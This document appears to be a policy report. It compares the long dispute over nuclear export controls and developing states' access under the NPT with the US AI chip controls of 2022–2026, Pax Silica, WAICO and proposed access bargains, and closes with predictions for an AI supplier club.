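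Suppliers also point to the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance, which Goodman reports rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Most of this increase reflects higher prices, a larger world population and more IAEA members. After adjusting for these factors, Goodman calculates that spending grew by about 50 per cent, a real but modest gain over 56 years.

The assistance also differs in kind from the disputed trade. Much of it goes to medicine, farming and water, and the IAEA attaches special conditions to projects in four areas it classes as sensitive. A country could receive a radiotherapy machine from the agency in the same year that a supplier refused it a machine tool. Goodman concludes that there is "little empirical evidence" that export controls infringe developing countries' rights. This fairly describes the public record, but the governments that could improve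 that record are mostly suppliers.

### Why some countries have reactors and others do not

By Goodman's count, six countries used nuclear power in 1968 and more than thirty do today. This growth is some evidence that controls did not close the market, but most of it came early. *Failing the formative phase*, a 2021 study by Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, finds that most countries with nuclear power began building their first sizeable plant between 1960 and 1980. Only China, Pakistan and Romania connected their first such plant to the grid between 1990 and 2010. Suppliers tightened their rules considerably in the same period, so an objector could reasonably suspect a connection.

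Brutschin and colleagues offer another explanation. They studied 79 countries that had a large enough electricity grid and had at some point expressed interest in nuclear power; 34 of them had nuclear power. Using data from 1950 to 2018, they tested which conditions predicted when a country would connect its first sizeable reactor. Rapid growth in electricity demand multiplied the odds more than tenfold, and heavy dependence on imported fuel tripled them. Larger economies were also more likely to connect a reactor.

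On this account, the spread of nuclear power stalled because suitable countries ran out. By the 1980s, nearly all the rich countries and Soviet allies with fast-growing demand had already introduced it. The exceptions were Turkey, where political instability had wrecked several attempts, and fuel exporters such as Australia and Norway. After 2000, demand grew quickly mainly in developing countries and major fuel exporters, many of which were less able to build a plant or had less reason to want one.

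This explanation leaves less for export controls to account for, but it does not rule them out. The study includes variables for nuclear accidents, oil prices, democracy and weapons programmes, but none for export controls. The NSG's rules may have had no effect, or their effect may be hidden in the results for other variables.

One result slightly supports the objectors. Countries whose foreign policy resembled that of the United States, judged by their votes at the United Nations, may have had odds about 50 per cent higher. Brutschin and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment with a major supplier helps. The same pattern would appear if suppliers were turning away governments they disliked, or if those governments were less interested in Western reactors.

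The study also reveals little about delay, because it counts a country as successful once its reactor is connected, however long that took. Iran had the most striking delay, and Brazil, Mexico and China also waited a long time. Iran's Bushehr plant went through a revolution and a war as well as a change of supplier, so it is hard to say how many of the lost years were due to export policy.

Two other studies reach partly different conclusions about reactors, but neither settles whether the controls reduced developing states' access. *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann 2011) examined reactor construction in 123 countries between 1965 and 2000. Countries built reactors mainly to meet growing energy needs and make their supply more secure, and major accidents made them much less likely to build. Fuhrmann also tested supply-side explanations. Brutschin and colleagues report that a defence pact with a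 major supplier made no significant difference, but that variable measures political ties, not export rules.

Fuhrmann also found no link between ratifying the NPT and building nuclear power plants. This weakens suppliers' claim that access is a benefit of membership. If the treaty had brought a large advantage, its parties should have built more reactors than similar countries outside it. But the comparison is weak because almost every country had joined by 2000.

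Using data on 166 countries from 1960 to 2017, Neumann, Sorge and colleagues (2020) found in *Democratic quality and nuclear power* that less democratic countries were more likely to introduce nuclear power, and that countries with nuclear warheads were more likely to keep it. Brutschin and colleagues doubt the first result because it does not account for Soviet help to allied governments in eastern Europe. In any case, neither democracy nor possession of warheads is a measure of export controls.

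Maletta and colleagues discuss these three studies alongside a 2024 article by Kim on why newcomers put nuclear programmes on hold. They observe that such studies have "tended not to highlight" export controls and instead emphasise domestic politics, economics and shocks such as accidents. This is weaker than a finding that controls made no difference, because a statistical study cannot detect the effect of something it does not measure.

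The studies show that many countries face other obstacles first. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Many Countries Are Ready for Nuclear-Powered Electricity?* describes a study of 126 nations, which suggests that countries that together account for more than 80 per cent of the potential growth in demand for low-carbon electricity may lack the economic or institutional strength to deploy nuclear power.

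Even the newcomers that found a supplier have struggled. Four countries were building their first plants in 2020, and all had money problems and delays, according to *Nuclear Power Worldwide* (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues, 2020). Three of the four, Bangladesh, Belarus and the United Arab Emirates, belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. Their reactors came from Russia and South Korea, both NSG members.

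### Whether export controls reduce trade

Other researchers have studied trade in advanced goods, and several measure controls. But most of their work covers countries that adopt their own export controls rather than buyers that suppliers turn away.

Jones and Karreth (2010), in *Assessing the Economic Impact of Adopting Strategic Trade Controls*, compared countries' trade in advanced technology with the United States and fifteen EU members from the mid-1990s to 2008. They found that passing export control laws did not reduce this trade. The US State Department commissioned the study to help persuade other governments to adopt such laws, so the department had an interest in the result. According to Maletta and colleagues, Pryor and Preble (2024) found that countries that adopt controls take a larger part in high-technology and dual-use trade, as both importers and exporters.

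The finding is only a correlation, and the cause may run the other way, because a country that already trades in advanced goods has more reason to write export control laws. If adopting controls does help a buyer, that suggests a developing state can improve its position by accepting the suppliers' rules. This is close to what the movement is complaining about, so it does not answer the charge of deprivation.

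In *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (2026), Fan, Handley and Limão studied trade between pairs of countries from 1965 to 2010. They found that countries in the same export control group traded considerably more with each other than non-members did. The effect was about as large as that of a preferential trade agreement, though it varied from group to group. The NSG is one of the groups for which they collected membership dates.

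Suppliers can cite this as evidence that common controls build trust and encourage trade. Outsiders can reply that if membership brings this benefit, being excluded harms them. Both could be right. But the study covers total trade, nearly all of which has nothing to do with nuclear technology. It also shows only that members did better than non-members, which is possible even if the non-members lost nothing.

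Sundaram and Richardson come closest to measuring a loss. They studied American exports in seven high-technology sectors from 1994 to 2004 and estimated the effect of national-security controls. The United States exported less than expected to importers they class as "high-threat", and more than expected to "medium-threat" importers and a large group of trusted ones. Nuclear trade could plausibly follow the same pattern, though the goods studied were not specifically nuclear. A few countries would then have lost substantially and most would show no visible loss, so an average across all developing states would hide the losses of those few.

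### Refusals on record

The best-known cases of denial differ in who was responsible. An NSG rule applies in principle to every buyer of a given kind. SIPRI distinguishes such controls from sanctions, which target one state or end-user and aim to change its behaviour. A supplier can also set its own terms in a bilateral agreement, or press another government to cancel a sale. The table sorts the main cases accordingly.

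| Buyer | What it could not get | What stood in the way | Treaty party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Pakistan, 1970s | French reprocessing plants | American pressure | South Korea yes, Pakistan no |
| Iran, 1983 | IAEA help with producing uranium compounds | American intervention at the agency | Yes |
| India, before 2008 | Most foreign reactors and fuel | American law from 1978, the NSG's safeguards condition from 1992 | No |
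| United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Its own enrichment or reprocessing | A promise in its nuclear agreement with the United States | Yes |
| South Korea, 2013 | Enrichment and reprocessing technology | American terms for a new bilateral agreement | Yes |
| Iran, after it was found in breach | Most nuclear trade | UN and national sanctions | Yes |
| Parties without an Additional Protocol, since 2011 | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | The NSG's criteria | Yes |

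The NSG's common rules were clearly an obstacle in only two of these cases, India and the parties without a protocol. The London guidelines may have made it easier for France to back out of its sales in the 1970s, but the pressure came from one government. Maletta and colleagues similarly argue that critics should direct much of their complaint at individual states rather than the NSG.

India is the best before-and-after test of an NSG rule. Its uranium imports after the 2008 exemption suggest that the rule had limited its fuel supply, but it has not gained new Western reactors, so removing a rule may not be enough to restore trade. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its losses do not show that suppliers deprived treaty parties of anything.

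Bilateral conditions probably affect more treaty parties than NSG rules do. The United States has 25 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 49 countries, and American officials use them to advance foreign and economic policy as well as to prevent proliferation. The United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment in return for American cooperation, although no NSG rule required it to, and then bought its reactors from South Korea.

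Politics also influences which countries suppliers help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers used them to strengthen political relationships, and found very little support for non-proliferation as an explanation of who received them. This is the best statistical evidence for the movement's complaint about "politically motivated" supply. But because the study covers signed agreements, it shows favouritism more directly than it shows denial.

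Sanctions are harder to separate from export controls than SIPRI's distinction suggests, because one country's sanctions can change another country's exports. *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* uses trade data since the end of the Cold War to show that other countries export fewer dual-use goods to a target when relevant American sanctions are in place. A buyer in a sanctioned country might blame the NSG when a German or Japanese company turns down its order, even though the company was responding to American sanctions.

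### Why the complaint continues

Export controls do not seem to have kept many developing countries from having nuclear power. They have mainly restricted access to enrichment and reprocessing, which none of the reactor studies was designed to explain. The 2011 criteria, for example, exclude Egypt from buying an enrichment plant, but Russia began building a nuclear power station there in 2022. Egypt would therefore appear as a success in a study that counts reactors.

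Egypt will still depend on others for fuel. The great majority of countries with reactors also need foreign sources for some essential part of the fuel cycle, as Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko note in *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*. This dependence barely reduces a buyer's electricity supply as long as deliveries continue, but it leaves the buyer unprotected if a supplier changes its mind. A state that mines uranium, such as South Africa, may also lose the income from processing it. These losses are real but hard to quantify, and they matter to only a few states.

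Most members of the movement will probably never want an enrichment plant, but they can still object to a rule that treats them as less trustworthy than the states that already have one. Since the 1980s, their case has relied more on equality than on economic harm. Goodman calls the debates over these rights "both bitter and pointless" and would rather discuss practical cooperation. More cooperation would help a country that needs cancer treatment or a reactor, but it would not satisfy a government that objects to its place in the system.

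That objection does not prove that the controls deprived states of access, however. The movement claims a material loss when it says that restrictions "seriously hamper" the use of nuclear energy, and so far the evidence supports that claim only for sensitive technology and for particular countries. Suppliers could make the claim easier to test by publishing yearly totals of their refusals to treaty parties for each type of item, without naming the buyers. These totals would be of little use to a smuggler. They would omit requests that states never made, but the movement's members could report those.

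## AI chip controls and promises of access in 2026

The NPT included a promise of access to nuclear technology before suppliers adopted most of their common rules. In AI, export controls came first, mostly from the United States acting alone, and the texts that mention access are newer and vaguer. None is known to give states a right comparable to the one in Article IV of the NPT. The closest is an agreement that 29 states signed in Shanghai in July 2026, but neither the United States nor its main chip-making partners are among the reported signatories.

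### Few makers, and one government with a long reach

Several countries share the work of making advanced AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those designs. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Printing the finest circuits on silicon requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* identifies ASML as the bottleneck in lithography. China makes its own AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, but without ASML's best machines.

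In the 1970s, a government that wanted a reactor could buy from French, German or Soviet suppliers instead of an American company, but there are far fewer alternative suppliers of the most advanced AI chips, and American law applies to most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, goods made abroad with American technology or software can need an American licence. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia may therefore need one even if it never enters the United States. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, widened this approach in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), which also covers chip-making equipment.

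The United States can restrict exports of most advanced chips without waiting for a consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) gives no participant this much power over another's exports. The United States depends more on other governments to restrict chip-making machines, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on these in 2023.

### From controls on China to a worldwide system

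The current controls date from 7 October 2022, when the bureau restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and chip-making equipment, as well as support for Chinese supercomputers. A year later it tightened the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and extended them to many other countries. Since November 2023 a company has needed a licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this applies wherever the company operates.

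The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the purpose of the controls as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier AI, "for military and civilian purposes". The bureau itself cites national security. If the firm is right, the controls have a wider aim than the nuclear ones, since nuclear suppliers have always said that they object to weapons, not to generating electricity.

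In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners were in the top tier and could buy almost freely. Countries under arms embargoes were in the bottom tier. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a national limit equal to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, although companies could get more by meeting security requirements. The rule also placed the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

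*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises an offer to give countries willing to accept safety and security measures access to the most advanced American models and the chips needed to train them. A single government made this promise and could withdraw it. No full member of the Non-Aligned Movement was in the top tier, and India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle tier.

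The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, 48 hours before companies had to comply, according to Kharon, a sanctions and trade research company. The administration called the requirements burdensome. Nvidia and several partner governments had opposed the rule, so it is hard to tell how much the governments' objections mattered. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department promised a replacement "in the future". On the same day, the department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American controls. A country that could not get enough Nvidia chips therefore also had a legal reason to avoid the main Chinese alternative.

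### Eighteen months without a settled rule

No replacement came for a year and a half, and lawyers disagreed about which rules still applied. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the press release announcing non-enforcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the 2025 framework was still legally in effect.

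Some buyers may have benefited from the confusion. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese companies may have bought advanced chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A single anonymous source in the supply chain put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. The bureau insists that the licence requirement had applied since 2023. The suspicion still matters, because the United States gave diversion as the reason for its next rule, which restricted Malaysia and four other countries.

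Meanwhile, the United States made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider certain exports case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, this carried out President Trump's decision to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The rule as published in the Federal Register also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold to customers for use in the United States, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen its remote users.

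No NSG guideline lets a supplier charge the buyer for permission. A government can defend refusing an export on security grounds, but this is harder if it allows the same export once the seller pays it a quarter of the revenue. The volume cap and the screening requirement suggest that officials still saw a risk.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from two groups of countries of concern to a favoured group, for which exporters can use more licence exceptions. The country accepted strict nuclear terms from the United States in 2009, and is now one of the few non-aligned states with privileged treatment on chips.

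### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removes most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights, and restores the earlier licence requirements for countries that the United States lists as national-security, missile-technology or arms-embargo concerns. It also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which were not on those lists. All except Brazil are full members of the Non-Aligned Movement, and Indonesia usually speaks for the non-aligned parties at NPT meetings.

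| Buyer of advanced AI chips | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Needs a licence wherever it operates |
| Local company in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Needs a licence |
| American-owned company in one of those five countries | Needs no licence if it qualifies, but the exporter must report the sale |
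| Data centre anywhere that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese or other embargoed companies | Needs a licence |

The exclusion for American-owned companies resembles the arrangements non-aligned states call a double standard more than any other part of the rule does. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian competitor has to apply for one. The bureau may trust American owners more because it can punish them more easily at home if chips are diverted. But the rule sorts buyers by the location of their headquarters, so an Indonesian company has to apply however good its record is.

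The rule also closes a gap as old as the chip controls. In 2009 and again in 2014, the bureau advised that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips in a third country that it could not have bought. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, a small fraction of the number in a large AI data centre.

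The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule makes a data centre in Thailand or Brazil partly responsible for enforcing American policy towards China, much as an NSG buyer must promise not to pass goods on.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The announcement says the United States wants the world to adopt its technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". Anyone, including the five governments, may comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule was already in force when the comment period began.

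### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the main group of states that coordinates on chips. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute, lists seven original signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates also took part in the launch, and Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD attended as guests.

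The group grew quickly. India signed early in 2026, at the end of an AI summit it was hosting, which was sooner than Bhandari had expected (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). The European Commission announced the EU's signature in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would join that week. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

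Members promise to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, so that they depend less on vulnerable supply chains. Another text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories by August. It seems to be the declaration that MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as committing governments to prefer growth over strict regulation of AI. As described in these accounts, neither text contains a common rule on who may buy chips.

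A smaller set of members moved closer to export controls in November 2026, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration. It aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises the question of how the governments will pay for and supervise them.

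Singapore, a member of Pax Silica from the start, signed this declaration in the same week that the United States made Singaporean companies apply for licences. Membership evidently does not guarantee access to chips, just as NPT membership does not guarantee a reactor.

### How far it resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Pax Silica, like the NSG, is informal. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the European Commission's confirmation that the declaration is a political statement without legal force. But the NSG has common guidelines, control lists and a system for reporting refusals, and Pax Silica has announced nothing comparable. In this respect, Pax Silica is closer to the seven governments that met in London in April 1975, before they had agreed on any conditions of supply.

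Pax Silica's membership is also very different from the NSG's. Four of the ten San Francisco signatories, India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are full members of the Non-Aligned Movement, compared with two of the NSG's 48 participants. The London group discussed admitting customers in 1975 but made no decision, whereas Pax Silica recruited them within months. The ten do not include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or Taiwan, where TSMC is based. Without those two governments, a club could agree on rules for advanced chips, but it would have to rely on American law to apply them to the two companies.

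Rivalry with China is another difference between the two groups. The Soviet Union helped found the NSG, and Russia and China now take part in it. By contrast, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, the United States has drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories that they cannot also join China's AI framework. Nuclear suppliers that distrusted one another could still agree that they did not want more nuclear-armed states. Pax Silica's members share no such interest with China, the buyer that the American controls mainly target.

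The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is closer to the NSG in form. It has 42 participating states and a dual-use list that includes electronics. But it decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so the United States and its partners adopted their recent chip controls outside it.

### What the treaties promise

The first international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, opened for signature in September 2024. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) describes its purpose as keeping AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its parties agree to cooperate and exchange information for that purpose, but do not promise one another technology. In the treaty's preamble, governments recognise the value of extending cooperation to other states that share the same values. Article IV of the NPT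 singles out "the developing areas of the world" without reference to their values.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, comes closer. A year after the proposal, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai with the UN secretary-general present. The signatories include Russia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) also lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

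The agreement's most relevant aim is "increasing access to AI technologies and services", which RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by a communications body of former Soviet states, lists among the organisation's objectives. The organisation's functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software. The Chinese ministry's summary mentions "shared benefits" and the good of all humanity. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, Article 2 of the agreement sets out the organisation's purposes.

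Such an objective sets an organisation's work, and is weaker than even the Article IV undertaking to facilitate exchange. If a WAICO member cannot buy chips, the objective alone gives it no claim against another member, and no claim at all against the United States or the Netherlands, which have not signed. By contrast, most of the main nuclear exporters made the Article IV promise themselves by joining the NPT.

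China could still deliver some of what the objective describes. Its companies publish strong open-weight models, which anyone can download, and sell their own chips. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November 2026 that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the Global South, so that all countries share in AI's "opportunities and dividends". *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that Guo also said China was taking the lead in ratifying the agreement and that the organisation had 38 founding members. WAICO is still waiting for most of them to ratify and has little to show yet.

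WAICO's founding agreement provides for a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Developing states therefore have a formal place in WAICO that they have never had in the NSG, but WAICO does not control the goods that the American rules restrict.

The United Nations has so far created forums for discussing AI. General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set the terms for an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to hold its first session in Geneva in July 2026. All UN members can take part in the dialogue, but it has no power over export licences.

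### Proposals that join controls to benefits

*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 essay by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, comes closest to the nuclear bargain. The title refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely (especially with states that would otherwise miss out), and coordinating to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Export controls on chips would serve the third commitment.

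The states that control the chips would then also be obliged to share the benefits, which WAICO does not achieve. But the promise is as open-ended as Article IV, because it sets no quantity or date and lets the suppliers decide which systems are safe enough to share.

What suppliers would share also matters. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, such as computing power, giving access to finished systems, and passing on some of the profits. Sharing the resources is comparable to supplying an enrichment plant, and giving access to finished systems is comparable to supplying fuel. A supplier can cut off access or fuel at any time.

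### What developing states have said

Developing states complained about access before Pax Silica existed. At their Havana summit in September 2023, the Group of 77 and China rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. This resembles the complaint that nuclear supplier groups deprive developing states of technology, though the declaration covers digital technology generally, not only chips. In July 2025, BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro asked for AI governance that meets the needs of the Global South.

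In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. The resolution calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, similar to the right in Article IV to nuclear energy "without discrimination". Co-sponsoring the resolution did not lead the United States to loosen its chip controls, and six months later it issued the three-tier framework. Nuclear suppliers had similarly accepted review conference language about not hampering trade while keeping their controls.

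China has made the most direct link between AI and export controls, partly through its peaceful uses resolutions. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide". PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's analysis, which contrasts WAICO's inclusive approach with an American one based on export controls and exclusive small groups. This is the Non-Aligned Movement's old charge of exclusion applied to chips, but China has its own interest in ending the controls.

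The agreements that governments sign may be better evidence of what they want. Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO in July 2026, four months before the new licence requirement. The timing does not show that Washington was punishing them, since it added Singapore, a Pax Silica founder, at the same time and cited diversion. Kazakhstan was due to join Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. It apparently wanted access to both American and Chinese technology, an option that the draft American letter would remove.

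## What the nuclear record predicts for an AI supplier club

Suppose an AI treaty eventually gives its parties a right like the one in Article IV of the NPT, and the states controlling advanced chips agree among themselves on conditions of sale. The nuclear dispute suggests how the other parties would respond, provided the two cases are alike in the respects that matter.

### Whether the comparison holds

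Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Most justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm and by the fact that both technologies have civilian and military uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and its inspectors one of the clearest precedents for AI.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", states would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Belfield concedes that critics may object to the agreement, as they do to the NPT, for dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. He names the United Arab Emirates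 and Saudi Arabia as buyers that could resent the limits.

Others reject the comparison. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) does so even though it describes the IAEA's inspections as extraordinarily successful outside Iraq. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons: AI has uses across the whole economy, no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and a country gains from AI gradually, whereas even one old nuclear weapon changes its position. The article concludes that an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them.

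These are good reasons to doubt that chip controls would stop the spread of AI, but weaker reasons to doubt that buyers would object, because a government can resent a control even if smugglers evade it. The predictions below require only that there are few sellers, many buyers and a promise that the two sides interpret differently. The chip market already meets the first two conditions.

Some critics add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which AI lacks. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that most proliferation crises were arguments about where that line was. The long dispute over enrichment supports this view.

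A harder problem is that the nuclear regime is a single case. Hatz notes that several of the reviewed scholars warn about this, since nobody can rerun history with a different treaty. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons offer a limited comparison because they also promise access to technology.

An AI treaty may also never get that far. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI.

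### Six predictions

The table gives an observation that would support each prediction and one that would count against it.

| Prediction | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties dispute a vague access promise for decades | Ten years on, parties still disagree on whether "access" means chips, rented computing or finished services | Parties agree on a quantity or a binding interpretation, or stop citing the clause |
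| Controls that add to the treaty draw more objection than controls that interpret it | Of two rules that cost buyers about the same, states protest mainly against the one with no basis in the text | Protest depends only on what a rule costs |
| An exemption for a favoured outsider does lasting damage to the club's case | States still cite the exemption ten years later, and other outsiders ask for the same terms | The complaint fades within a few years, or the outsider joins the treaty |
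| Objectors stay in the treaty but withhold support for stronger verification | Parties refuse optional inspections of data centres and give refused exports as a reason | Parties leave over refused chips, or back the inspections while their complaint continues |
| A large state hit by the controls takes up the objectors' cause | It sponsors texts on access for everyone while its own dispute lasts | It bargains only for itself, or developing states decline its help |
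| Openness about the rules softens the complaint but does not end it | Critics stop complaining of secrecy but still complain of exclusion | Publication ends the complaint, or changes nothing |

### Disputed words and added conditions

Negotiators often choose vague words because they cannot agree on an amount. Both sides can then sign, but neither has much reason to accept the other's reading later. Suppliers and developing states have argued over "the fullest possible exchange" in Article IV for about fifty years. Maletta and colleagues describe similarly long-running disputes over the promises in the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Disputes under three treaties support this prediction, which makes it the safest of the six.

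A promise of access to AI would probably be even harder to interpret. One government might think its citizens have access if they can use a foreign chatbot, while another might expect enough chips to train its own models. The parties could avoid much of this argument by specifying the goods or services promised and the minimum amount, but the suppliers might then refuse to sign.

The prediction about added controls assumes that consent matters, since governments agreed to the NPT's export clause but not to the conditions suppliers added later. Developing states largely tolerated the Zangger Committee's trigger list but attacked the London guidelines. The Carnegie Endowment says the treaty's role eroded as decisions on nuclear trade moved from the NPT to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

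But the London guidelines were also stricter than the trigger list, so buyers may have objected to the burden they imposed rather than their origin. The Non-Aligned Movement later supported comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply, a requirement that arguably went beyond the treaty's text but burdened only states outside the treaty. The burden on buyers therefore explains at least part of the pattern, and the prediction deserves only moderate confidence.

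It also depends on how governments draft the AI treaty. If the treaty promises access but has no export clause for a club to interpret, buyers can treat all the club's controls as additions to the treaty.

### Exemptions and verification

Suppliers justify their conditions to treaty parties by saying that every buyer has to meet them. If they then waive a condition for a state outside the treaty, they lose that argument and give critics an example. When the UN secretary-general collected states' views in 2022, fourteen years after the NSG exempted India, Pakistan was still complaining of special treatment.

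The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2016 that experts also disagreed about the exemption. Some thought it was overdue because India had been unfairly embargoed and was too important to ignore. Others thought the group had betrayed the NPT for strategic reasons unrelated to non-proliferation. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) sees a wider pattern of powerful members interpreting the group's rules, or making exceptions to them, to suit national interests that other members did not share.

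The exemption for India did more lasting damage to the suppliers' argument than to their cooperation. No government left the NSG over it, and three years later the group agreed on stricter rules for enrichment technology. An AI club could weaken its own argument in the same way if it let a strategically useful state outside the treaty buy chips on terms that it denied to the treaty's parties.

Objectors are likely to stay in an AI treaty because, as with the NPT, a state that leaves gives up its claim to access. A government gives up much less by refusing an optional inspection, and the refusal denies suppliers something they want. Many non-aligned states have concluded an Additional Protocol even though their movement resists making it a standard, so individual states may accept inspections that objectors oppose as a group.

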